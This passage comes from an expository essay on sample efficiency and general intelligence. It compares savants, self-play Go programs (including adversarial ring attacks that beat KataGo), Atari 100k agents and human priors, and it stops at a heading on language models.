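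According to other theories, savants have unusual priors. One holds that close attention to detail and a drive to find rules help them notice regularities that others miss. Another, based on perception, holds that a person who can identify a musical note by ear, for example, may be unusually good at matching the elements of one system to those of another, as FC matched notes to days. In the questionnaires, savants reported a stronger drive to find rules and greater sensitivity to sights and sounds than other autistic people, but no greater attention to detail. Someone with priors like these would still learn from examples, but would learn quickly only when the material had structure that fit them.

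Exceptional memory is hard to treat as a separate cause of savant skill because it is usually limited to the savant's own field. It may be a result of expertise, since experts in general remember more of the material they work with. If calendar savants relied on rote memory alone, they could not name the weekday of a date they had not memorized.

Hughes and colleagues also tested learning directly. They spent about 35 minutes teaching 58 people rules for working out the weekday of dates in 2015. None of the 13 savants in the group already had this skill. In the final test the savants averaged 74 per cent, the other autistic people 58 per cent, and the people without autism 77 per cent, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The savants were slower, taking about 18 seconds on the harder dates, compared with about 12 for the other groups.

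So in this small experiment, having one savant skill did not help people learn another more accurately. But the lesson supplied the rules, and savants may do best when they have to find the rules themselves.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, made a related comparison with AI in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He was trying to explain why language models did so well on hard tests but could still make silly mistakes. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, and when asked to fix that, bring back the first.

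Sutskever imagined two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and Patel chose the second. Sutskever agreed and said that models are like the first student, but more extreme. Developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations and train the model on all of them. He was not surprised that skill acquired this way might not carry over to other work. He also suspected that companies choose training tasks that resemble the public tests they want to do well on.

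Sutskever made the broader claim that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was describing the models of late 2025 and offered no measurements to support this. Two days after reporting the interview, The Decoder (2025) added his clarification that larger models would keep improving but "something important" would still be missing.

The second student's result is stronger evidence of wider ability because it took so little practice. But when Patel asked what that student had before the 100 hours began, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor. It might be faster learning, or years of mathematics, which would count as a prior. The comparison with savants is also imperfect, because Christopher could not live independently, whereas there is no sign in the story that the first student is bad at anything else.

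### Many skills, unevenly spread

An obvious objection to the savant comparison is that a language model has far too many skills. A program that writes essays, translates and answers questions about law and biology is not as narrow as a calendar calculator. Human experts also have uneven abilities, and Goldfeder and colleagues describe human intelligence itself as a collection of specialised capabilities.

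This reply counts strongly against any standard that requires even performance across abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes to compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, and treats a score above the human median on all ten as one important pattern. Few people would score that well. If the ten abilities were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. The abilities are positively correlated in people, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only about 9 per cent of people would be above the median on all ten.

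Ordinary experts have at least basic competence across everyday tasks. A chess champion may be mediocre at most things but can still follow a conversation and run a household. The term "jagged" describes systems that lack this baseline. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that match experts at many difficult tasks but fail at some tasks that most people find simple.

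An early attempt to put numbers on this was *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, which gave equal weight to ten areas of human ability. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, scored 57 per cent overall. It had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected that equal weights let a high score in one area make up for a complete lack of ability in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) deals with this by changing how the scores are averaged:

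$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in area $i$, and lowering $p$ makes weak areas count for more. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57 per cent. With $p = 0.5$ it gets 49 per cent, and as $p$ approaches zero, so does GPT-5's overall score, because it scored zero in one area. That is too harsh for a test of general intelligence, because a blind person would score zero for visual processing and so zero overall.

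Newer studies compare patterns of ability in more detail. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared their results with published human results. In one task, which involves judging whether the current item matches one from a few steps earlier, the models wrongly reported matches for ordinary non-matching items about 26 percentage points more often than people did. The models' stated confidence was also a poorer guide than people's to whether they were right. These findings may not hold for the strongest commercial models, and converting tasks usually done on a screen into text may make them harder or easier for reasons unrelated to ability.

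*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that several systems had much the same relative strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, instrumental reasoning and object permanence, the knowledge that things continue to exist when out of sight. Similar training may explain this pattern.

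Researchers disagree about how far one ability predicts another. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Yet *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between science and coding scores across 34 models. Developers reported most of these scores themselves. Even with this correlation, a model's coding score predicted its science score only to within about 16 percentage points either way. The correlation could arise because developers train each new model harder on both subjects, so it does not show that learning one helps with the other.

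Predicting a model's results on unfamiliar tasks provides more direct evidence. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a method that does this from a profile of the model's abilities. If such predictions are reliable, a model's successes are related to one another. That wouldn't show that the model has general ability, because a profile could predict failure as accurately as success. For example, an accurate profile of Christopher would have predicted his trouble with the past tense in Epun.

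Patel suggested two ways to deal with the gaps. Developers could train models on a wider range of tasks, or find a method by which learning one task improves performance on others. Both would raise the scores and make the profile more even. A tester would have to tell them apart by choosing a field the developers had not prepared the model for and measuring how much training it needed there.

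## Go programs: superhuman play from self-play

The source of a board game program's skill is easier than usual to identify, because its developers can list exactly what they gave it. Deep Blue, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero all reached or passed the level of the best human players, but their developers gave them very different things to start with.

### Three routes to the top

Deep Blue, which won a match against Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined search with a hand-built evaluation function. It searched through sequences of moves and replies, then scored the resulting positions by features that people had chosen, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, describes the leading chess programs as highly tuned to chess.

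In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody could find good enough rules of thumb for judging Go positions, so programs had to learn to judge them. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* explains that AlphaGo first studied 30 million moves by human experts and then played against itself, which took several months of computer time.

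*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples, starting with the rules and random moves. After three days and about five million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh concludes that such systems can do much better than ones that rely on human expertise.

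AlphaGo Zero played about five million games against itself in three days, or about 19 games a second. A person who played ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to play that many. AlphaGo Zero learnt quickly because it played so fast, but it learnt very little from each game, so its sample efficiency was poor.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, training a separate network for each. The chess network trained on about 40 million games of self-play. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero could still beat Stockfish because its network directed the search towards promising moves.

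### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improve by repeating four steps:

1. **Network.** A neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The policy is a probability for each possible next move, and the value is an estimate of who will win. The weights are random at first, so both outputs are nearly useless.
2. **Tree search.** Before each move, the program explores possible continuations and builds them into a tree, one position at a time. It spends more time on moves that the policy favours and on moves that have led to positions with a high value. Each trip down the tree is called a visit, and the program usually plays the move with the most visits.
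3. **Game result.** The program plays both sides to the end, and the rules determine the winner. It stores the positions, the share of visits each move received, and the result.
4. **Update.** Training adjusts the weights to bring the policy closer to the shares of visits and the value closer to the actual result. The updated network then plays the next games.

Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the update tries to reduce this error:

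$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

Here $z$ is the result for the player to move (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), $v$ is the network's value, $p_a$ is the policy's probability for move $a$, and $\pi_a$ is that move's share of the visits.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the network gave three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and the position a value of 0.6. The search spent 25 per cent of its visits on the first move, 70 per cent on the second and 5 per cent on the third, and the player won. The first part of the error is $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$. The second part is about 1.10, and would fall to 0.75 if the policy matched the search exactly. The update makes the second move more likely and raises the value of the position.

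The loop works because looking ahead usually produces a better move than the network's first guess. The network learns to guess that better move immediately, so the next search starts from better guesses. Nobody has to label the good moves, since the rules and the final result are enough for the program to learn from.

### How general is the method?

This is ordinary learning, because the same procedure can produce skill at many games. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-player could be both general and strong. Shogi has about $10^{71}$ possible positions and chess about $10^{47}$, and the games call for different styles of play, but neither needed a different kind of program. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) notes that other researchers have since used the method to reach superhuman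 play in Hex and Gomoku.

It does depend on strong priors, even without human games to copy. The developers supply a perfect simulator of the game, in which the program can try any move and see exactly what follows. Every game ends with a clear result, and playing another one costs very little. Few activities outside games are like this: a diplomat cannot replay a negotiation five million times. (Some later systems learn their own simulator, which lets them manage with far fewer real games.)

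The successes are therefore good evidence that the method will learn another board game, given the rules and enough computing power. They are much weaker evidence that any one trained network has general ability, since each specializes in its own game. Until 2022, few people had reason to doubt that a network trained on Go was at least thoroughly competent at Go.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

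KataGo is an open-source Go program trained by a version of the AlphaZero loop, with some hand-designed additions. An early version beat ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a program stronger than any human could still have a serious weakness.

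Researchers trained an opponent, which they called an adversary, by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. The adversary's network started with random weights and learnt only from the adversary's own moves. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules put the adversary ahead. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, but partly because of how the rules count stones that human players would treat as lost. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost every game, so they trained another.

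The new adversary's plan depends on Go's capture rule. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a group has no liberties left, the opponent captures all of it. The adversary places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late, and losing so many stones at once decides the game.

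For most of such a game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99 per cent, and it often collapses only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues thought that in one game they analysed, even someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move.

They also tested whether the ring itself was responsible. In a position from a real game, changing the colour of one stone broke the ring but altered the score by at most one point and left the best next moves the same. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that networks like KataGo's have trouble judging a group that forms a ring, a shape that rarely comes up in normal play.

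The adversary's results against KataGo without the passing restriction were:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits at the last point where it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five.

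The adversary was not good at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's ranking. It may have done a little worse against people because its search still predicted their moves as if KataGo were playing, but a strong player would very likely have ranked higher even with that handicap.

People could use the plan too. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur who was the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 out of 15 against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not trained against. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players later used similar attacks to beat several other leading programs. The adversary itself did less well against two other programs that it had never trained against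 and that even the best human players almost never beat. It won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting about 0.08 per cent of its training games from hand-picked positions with rings. Within months, the original adversary lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and the retrained adversary won 47 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

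Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and tried two more. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat the program and training the program to beat the adversary. For the other, they trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighbouring patches, and Wu had suggested that this might lead it to judge large groups by a local shortcut. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each defended program.

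| Defence | Program's search per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All four of these attackers used rings. Another attacker found a different flaw in the December 2023 version of KataGo. It could get KataGo to give away two stones in a way that brought a dead group back to life. This attacker won 91 per cent of games when KataGo had 512 visits, but far fewer when KataGo searched more deeply.

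The defences helped. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. Another attacker, trained separately, beat it 81 per cent of the time at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against one fixed attack took few resources. But the defences did not work against new kinds of ring, although people found the variations about equally easy to deal with. A program that had learnt the general idea of a surrounded ring would not need to learn each variation separately.

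Ju and colleagues had more success with a mixture of convolutional and transformer layers. They used 24 games supplied by Wang's team and estimated that the change cut the probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. The improvement is large, but it was measured on a fixed set of games. Tseng and colleagues found fixed attacks fairly easy to stop and new ones much harder, so training a new attacker against the mixed network would be a better test.

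Given the transformer result, the convolutional network is probably not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely see positions that expose a mistake they all share. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead.

### AlphaStar and the fixed opponent

DeepMind had already used a population of this kind for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and they can't see everything the opponent is doing. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, which put it among the best human players but not above all of them.

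It first learnt to imitate moves from about 971,000 human games. At roughly ten minutes each, these come to about 18.5 years of play. It then practised in a league of agents that played one another. DeepMind did not publish the total length of this practice, but it can be estimated from the details of the training:

- There were 12 training setups, which ran for 44 days.
- Each setup processed about 50,000 agent steps a second. It used each step twice, so about 25,000 a second were new.
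- The average step covered about 0.369 seconds of game time.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is

$$12 \times 25{,}000 \times 0.369 \times 44 \times 86{,}400 \approx 4.2 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 13,300 years. This covers the whole league and comes to about 1,100 years for each setup.

Yarrow Bouchard, who thinks AGI is far away, uses AlphaStar to argue that general intelligence requires fast learning. Bouchard deliberately exaggerates a professional's practice, imagining 16 hours of play a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years in total. Bouchard compares this with a figure of 60,000 years for AlphaStar's self-play and concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The estimate of 13,300 years lowers the ratio to about 570. That is still very large, though the professional also has years of experience with other games and with the world in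 general.

Bouchard also argues that AlphaStar's results depended on opponents having little time to study it. Five games in one sitting favour the program, but over a hundred games in a month a professional would learn to exploit its habits, while AlphaStar would stay the same. As anecdotal support, Bouchard mentions that some top players thought AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because there were so few Grandmasters that the same people kept playing against it.

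KataGo is a partial test of this argument. Once Pelrine knew the plan, he beat a fixed program almost every time, as Bouchard would expect. But people had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their adversary did. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. So people may overtake a fixed program after studying it, but in this case years of study were not enough until a computer had found the weakness.

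### Human blind spots

The KataGo defeats show that a program can get superhuman results without using the concepts people use. A human player counts a group's liberties the same way whatever its shape. KataGo's network evaluates groups some other way, which works very well in ordinary positions but fails badly for certain ring-shaped groups. Ordinary games could not reveal the difference, however many KataGo won, because such groups hardly ever occurred in them.

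Such a flaw does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, because people have systematic blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. And nobody has tested a Go professional as severely as Wang and colleagues tested KataGo. An attacker would need a copy of the professional who never learnt from a defeat, would play any number of games, and would reveal the likely reply to any position. With that access, an attacker might well find a plan that beat the professional every time.

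People differ more clearly from KataGo in how they recover from mistakes. Someone who knows about the illusion can use a ruler, and Tseng and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell novices how to defend against the ring attack. KataGo needed many specially prepared training games to resist one version of the attack, and then lost to the next version. The failed defences are therefore stronger evidence of poor learning ability than the original defeats.

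## Atari games: learning in two hours of play

AlphaZero had the rules of each game and a perfect simulator to practise in. Agents that play Atari video games usually get only the picture on the screen and the score, and have to discover by trial and error what their actions do. Researchers first used these games to test how well an agent could play, and later limited the amount of practice to test how fast it could learn.

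### DQN and Frostbite

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN (deep Q-network), which learnt 49 Atari games with a single method. Its neural network takes in the screen and estimates, for each possible action, the total reward that will follow, with distant rewards counting for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acts at random to explore. After each move, training shifts the estimate towards the reward the agent received plus its highest estimate for the next screen. DQN also stores its past moves and trains on them again, a technique called experience replay. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance fell severely when the researchers switched replay off.

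DQN reached human level or better on 29 of the games, but Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, pointed out how much practice it needed. DQN's developers trained a new network for each game on 200 million frames, about 924 hours of play. The professional games tester who set the human scores had practised each game for about two hours, though he or she had probably played some before.

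The contrast was sharpest in Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. After 924 hours, DQN scored less than 10 per cent of the tester's score. A later version reached 83 per cent, but it scored only 19 per cent after 116 hours and less than 3.5 per cent after two hours. Random play scores about 1.5 per cent. Two of Lake's co-authors tried the game after watching an expert on video for two minutes. They scored 3,520 and 4,060 points after about five minutes of practice, and 7,810 and 6,710 within 20 minutes. The tester's average was 4,335. The trial was informal, and the two players were keen and had seen a video, but those advantages can't account for a gap of hundreds of hours.

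Lake and colleagues also suspected that DQN had learnt something different from what people learn. Someone who knows Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by just a few points, while DQN would need retraining. They predicted that changing how the objects look would also ruin its play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) later tested trained agents on altered games. Average Frostbite scores of 278 to 301 fell to between 4 and 11 when the experimenters moved the floes. In Freeway, where the player crosses a road, stopping all the cars at the edge should make the game easier. One of three sets of results rose to 39, but the other two fell from 33 to zero.

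By then researchers wanted agents to learn quickly as well as play well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a forecasting survey, includes as a milestone an agent that beats novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no knowledge of the particular game. According to the survey, DQN had already beaten professional testers at 47 per cent of games, but only after hundreds of hours.

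### The Atari 100k test

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues gave an agent only 100,000 decisions to learn each game. The game repeats each chosen action for four frames, so at 60 frames a second this is just under two hours of play. Their limit became a standard benchmark, Atari 100k, which uses 26 games.

Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

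$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Scores are normalised so that random play gets 0 and the human standard is 1. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the human 14.6, so an agent that scores 20.8 has a normalised score of 41.5 / 35.3, or about 1.18.

The human figures have hardly changed since 2015, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses those of the 2015 tester. Papers on Atari 100k often call a score above 1 "superhuman", but it means beating the average score of one professional tester who had practiced for about two hours. That is much easier than beating the world's best players, as the Go programs did.

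### How EfficientZero V2 learns a game

DQN's method makes little progress in two hours of play. EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) learns more from the same experience by building a model of the game and using it to plan. It descends from MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learnt its own model of the game instead of starting with the rules.

One part of its network turns the screen into a compact list of numbers, called a state. Another takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. During training, the program compares these predictions with what happened in the game, so it can learn from every move, including the many that leave the score unchanged. Two more parts supply a policy and a value, as in AlphaZero.

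Before acting, the program searches ahead from several candidate actions, much as AlphaZero does, but inside the learnt model. It values an imagined sequence of $H$ moves by

$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat r_{H-1} + \gamma^H \hat v_H$$

where each $\hat r$ is a predicted reward, $\hat v_H$ is the estimated value of the final state, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. With invented figures and a discount of 0.9, suppose one action leads to no reward for two moves, then a reward of 1 and a state worth 5. Its value is 0.81 + 0.729 × 5, or about 4.5. Another action brings a reward of 1 immediately, then nothing, and leads to a state worth 2. That comes to about 2.5, so the program prefers to wait.

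Like AlphaZero, the program learns from each new search. It also uses its current model to search old recordings of its play again, so it can still learn from a move in the first few minutes near the end of training. This is risky while the model is poor, because the model's errors carry over into the values. Early in training, and for recent moves, the program relies more on the rewards it actually received.

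### High averages and complete failures

EfficientZero V2 has a reported mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and it beats the human score in 15 of the 26 games. (The published scores for individual games give a mean of about 2.68 and a median of about 1.23.) The original EfficientZero, from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), was the first agent to beat the human on both mean and median score after two hours of play. Six years earlier, DQN had a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 on the same 26 games, using 500 times as much data.

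The averages hide enormous differences between games:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.18 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 | 0.25 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
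| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

A few very high scores can raise the mean a lot. An agent that scored 13.8 in Breakout and zero in twelve other games would still have a mean above 1. Leaving out Breakout and Demon Attack cuts EfficientZero V2's mean from 2.68 to 1.81. The median is a better guide to typical performance, but EfficientZero V2 could do even worse in the eleven games it loses without changing the median.

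The worst failures tend to come in games that need a long series of correct actions before any reward arrives. An agent that never reaches the reward by chance has nothing to plan towards. Luck and design details also matter. The original EfficientZero scored 21.8 in Freeway, while its successor, EfficientZero V2, scored 0. In Frostbite, EfficientZero V2's score after two hours is less than a third of what Lake's co-authors scored after five minutes. The choice of games already favours machines. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes the 26 games as needing no advanced exploration or memory, though Private Eye seems a poor fit for that description.

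More recent agents still play some games badly. *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces one such agent, reports 1,183 points in Alien and 158 in Amidar, where the tester scored 7,128 and 1,720. Feigenbaum and colleagues raised the score of an earlier agent, BBF, from 0.84 to 0.96 by averaging the estimates of five networks. These scores are interquartile means, which leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results and so exclude the most lopsided wins. The interquartile mean of EfficientZero V2's average scores in each game is about 1.3, but the comparison is rough because Feigenbaum and colleagues averaged separate runs and gave their agents less training per move than BBF's best setting.

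All these agents train a new network for each game, as AlphaZero did. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) instead trains one model to play all the games, and it reaches 110.4 per cent of the human score. That is closer to a single system with many skills, but the researchers tested the model only on games it had practised.

### Does imagined practice count?

The two-hour limit applies only to real play. The agent that Kaiser and colleagues built in 2019 learnt to predict the next frames of a game, practised inside its own predictions, and then returned to the real game for more data. Each practice run lasted only about 50 steps, because small errors in the predictions soon added up. In total, the agent took 15.2 million steps in the simulated game, or about 280 hours at normal speed, compared with about 100,000 steps, or two hours, in the real one.

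A more extreme case is Dreamer 4, which learnt a simulator of the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It then learnt to obtain diamonds, a long and difficult task, by practising only in the simulator. An essay on the forum LessWrong cites Dreamer and EfficientZero V2 as signs that machines can learn from little real experience if they use more computing power on each piece of it.

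Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about AI safety and the brain, replied that practice in a learnt simulator is still practice. If AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules of chess and had played the other 39,999,900 in simulation, Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still want to know about all 40 million. He added that people mostly stop paying attention to the world when they replay something in their heads, so their mental practice uses up waking time instead of adding to it. When someone asked whether people might unconsciously run much faster simulations, Byrnes thought this implausible, though he didn't give his reasons there.

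"Two hours" is misleading as a comparison with a person. The number of real attempts is still the relevant measure for a robot that can break, or for any activity where real attempts are scarce. The learnt model is also an achievement, because EfficientZero V2 works out enough of the rules from the screen to plan its moves. But this doesn't show that the agent learns as much as a person from each hour of practice.

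### Taking away what people already know

People bring a great deal of prior knowledge to a new video game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, and takes a key to a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same underlying layout. About 120 people played each version, without instructions.

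| Version of the game | Average time to finish, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 |
| Background hides which surfaces can support or be climbed | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy | 6.1 |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks hide which things are objects | 7.7 |
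| All the visual clues masked together | 20 |

In the last version, players died about 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original, and moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the experimenters had to raise the pay. Knowing that keys open doors was useful, but it mattered less than the more basic assumptions that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike.

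Dubey and colleagues checked whether the masked versions were just harder to see by running a learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding the objects or their meanings made no significant difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge of them. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network has the assumption that they do built in.

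Priors can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

Even with the visual clues masked, people learned faster than the machines of the time. They had made about 3,000 key inputs a minute in an easier game, and at that rate their 20 minutes of play amounts to roughly 60,000 inputs. The learning agent needed about 4 million to solve the easier game. Some of people's remaining advantage must come from other prior knowledge, because they still knew what the arrow keys did and which way things fall. Dubey and colleagues struggled to finish the game themselves when they also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

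### Giving a machine what people know

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tried the reverse experiment in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. They built a program called EMPA with human-like notions of objects, agents and goals, and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its appearance.

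EMPA assumes that a game consists of types of object, rules for what happens when two types touch, and conditions for winning and losing. It searches for the set of rules that best explains what it has seen. If a red block disappears when the player touches it, rule sets in which red blocks disappear become more probable, and EMPA predicts that every red block will do the same. It also explores by planning to bring together types of object that it has not yet seen touch.

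With ten types of object, there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible rule sets. About 125 yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify one of them if each answer ruled out half of those remaining. A few minutes of well-chosen contacts can provide much of that information.

Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency by

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

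Someone who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times the 0.0000032 scored by an agent that wins two of them in 250,000 steps. EMPA's efficiency on this measure was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. An improved version of DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

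EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions, whereas DQN had to work from an image. The rules it could consider also came from the programming language in which the games were written, so the correct rules, or something close to them, were nearly always among its hypotheses. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might not work in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

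### Priors or a better way of learning?

Both experiments seem to show that priors speed up learning, since people learn more slowly without their usual priors and a machine given similar priors learns faster. In the discussion with Byrnes, one commenter concluded that much of human speed comes from priors and that known learning methods could match it if they started with as much prior knowledge. One objection was that EMPA is not a neural network, so its success is no evidence about how efficiently neural networks can learn.

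The objection is correct that nobody has shown DQN would learn like a person if it had EMPA's knowledge, and it isn't obvious how to put that knowledge into a network's weights. But EMPA does show that learning these games in minutes doesn't require a mysterious algorithm, since it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which is centuries old.

EMPA differs from DQN in more than its priors. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its curiosity-driven exploration with random exploration, it kept all its assumptions about objects and rules, yet it left about as many games unwon as the improved DQN did. Removing parts of its planner also made it perform much worse. So the program needed a good way to choose what to try next as well as knowledge of what games are like. Counting curiosity as a prior, on the grounds that evolution may have supplied it, would stretch the term to cover almost everything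 except the final updating of beliefs.

Many human priors are also learned. According to the studies that Dubey and colleagues cite, infants have a primitive notion of objects by two months, but cannot recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. People also have to learn that keys open doors. A reviewer made a similar point to Lake and colleagues, arguing that DQN starts from scratch while a person has already faced a long series of related problems. They agreed, and replied that machines needed to learn to build on earlier experience.

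Priors therefore explain much of why people learn new games so quickly, but these experiments can't show how much of the remaining difference comes from the method of learning. A better test would give a neural network long and varied training, then measure how quickly it learns a new game. Testing language models on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to this.

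## Language: a child's words against a model's training text

Language models have the long and varied training that Atari agents lack, but that training takes far more text than anyone could read. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) treats sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence and estimates how far models fall short of people on it. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. A token is the unit of text a language model reads, about three quarters of an English word. The most advanced models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold".

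### How the ratio moves

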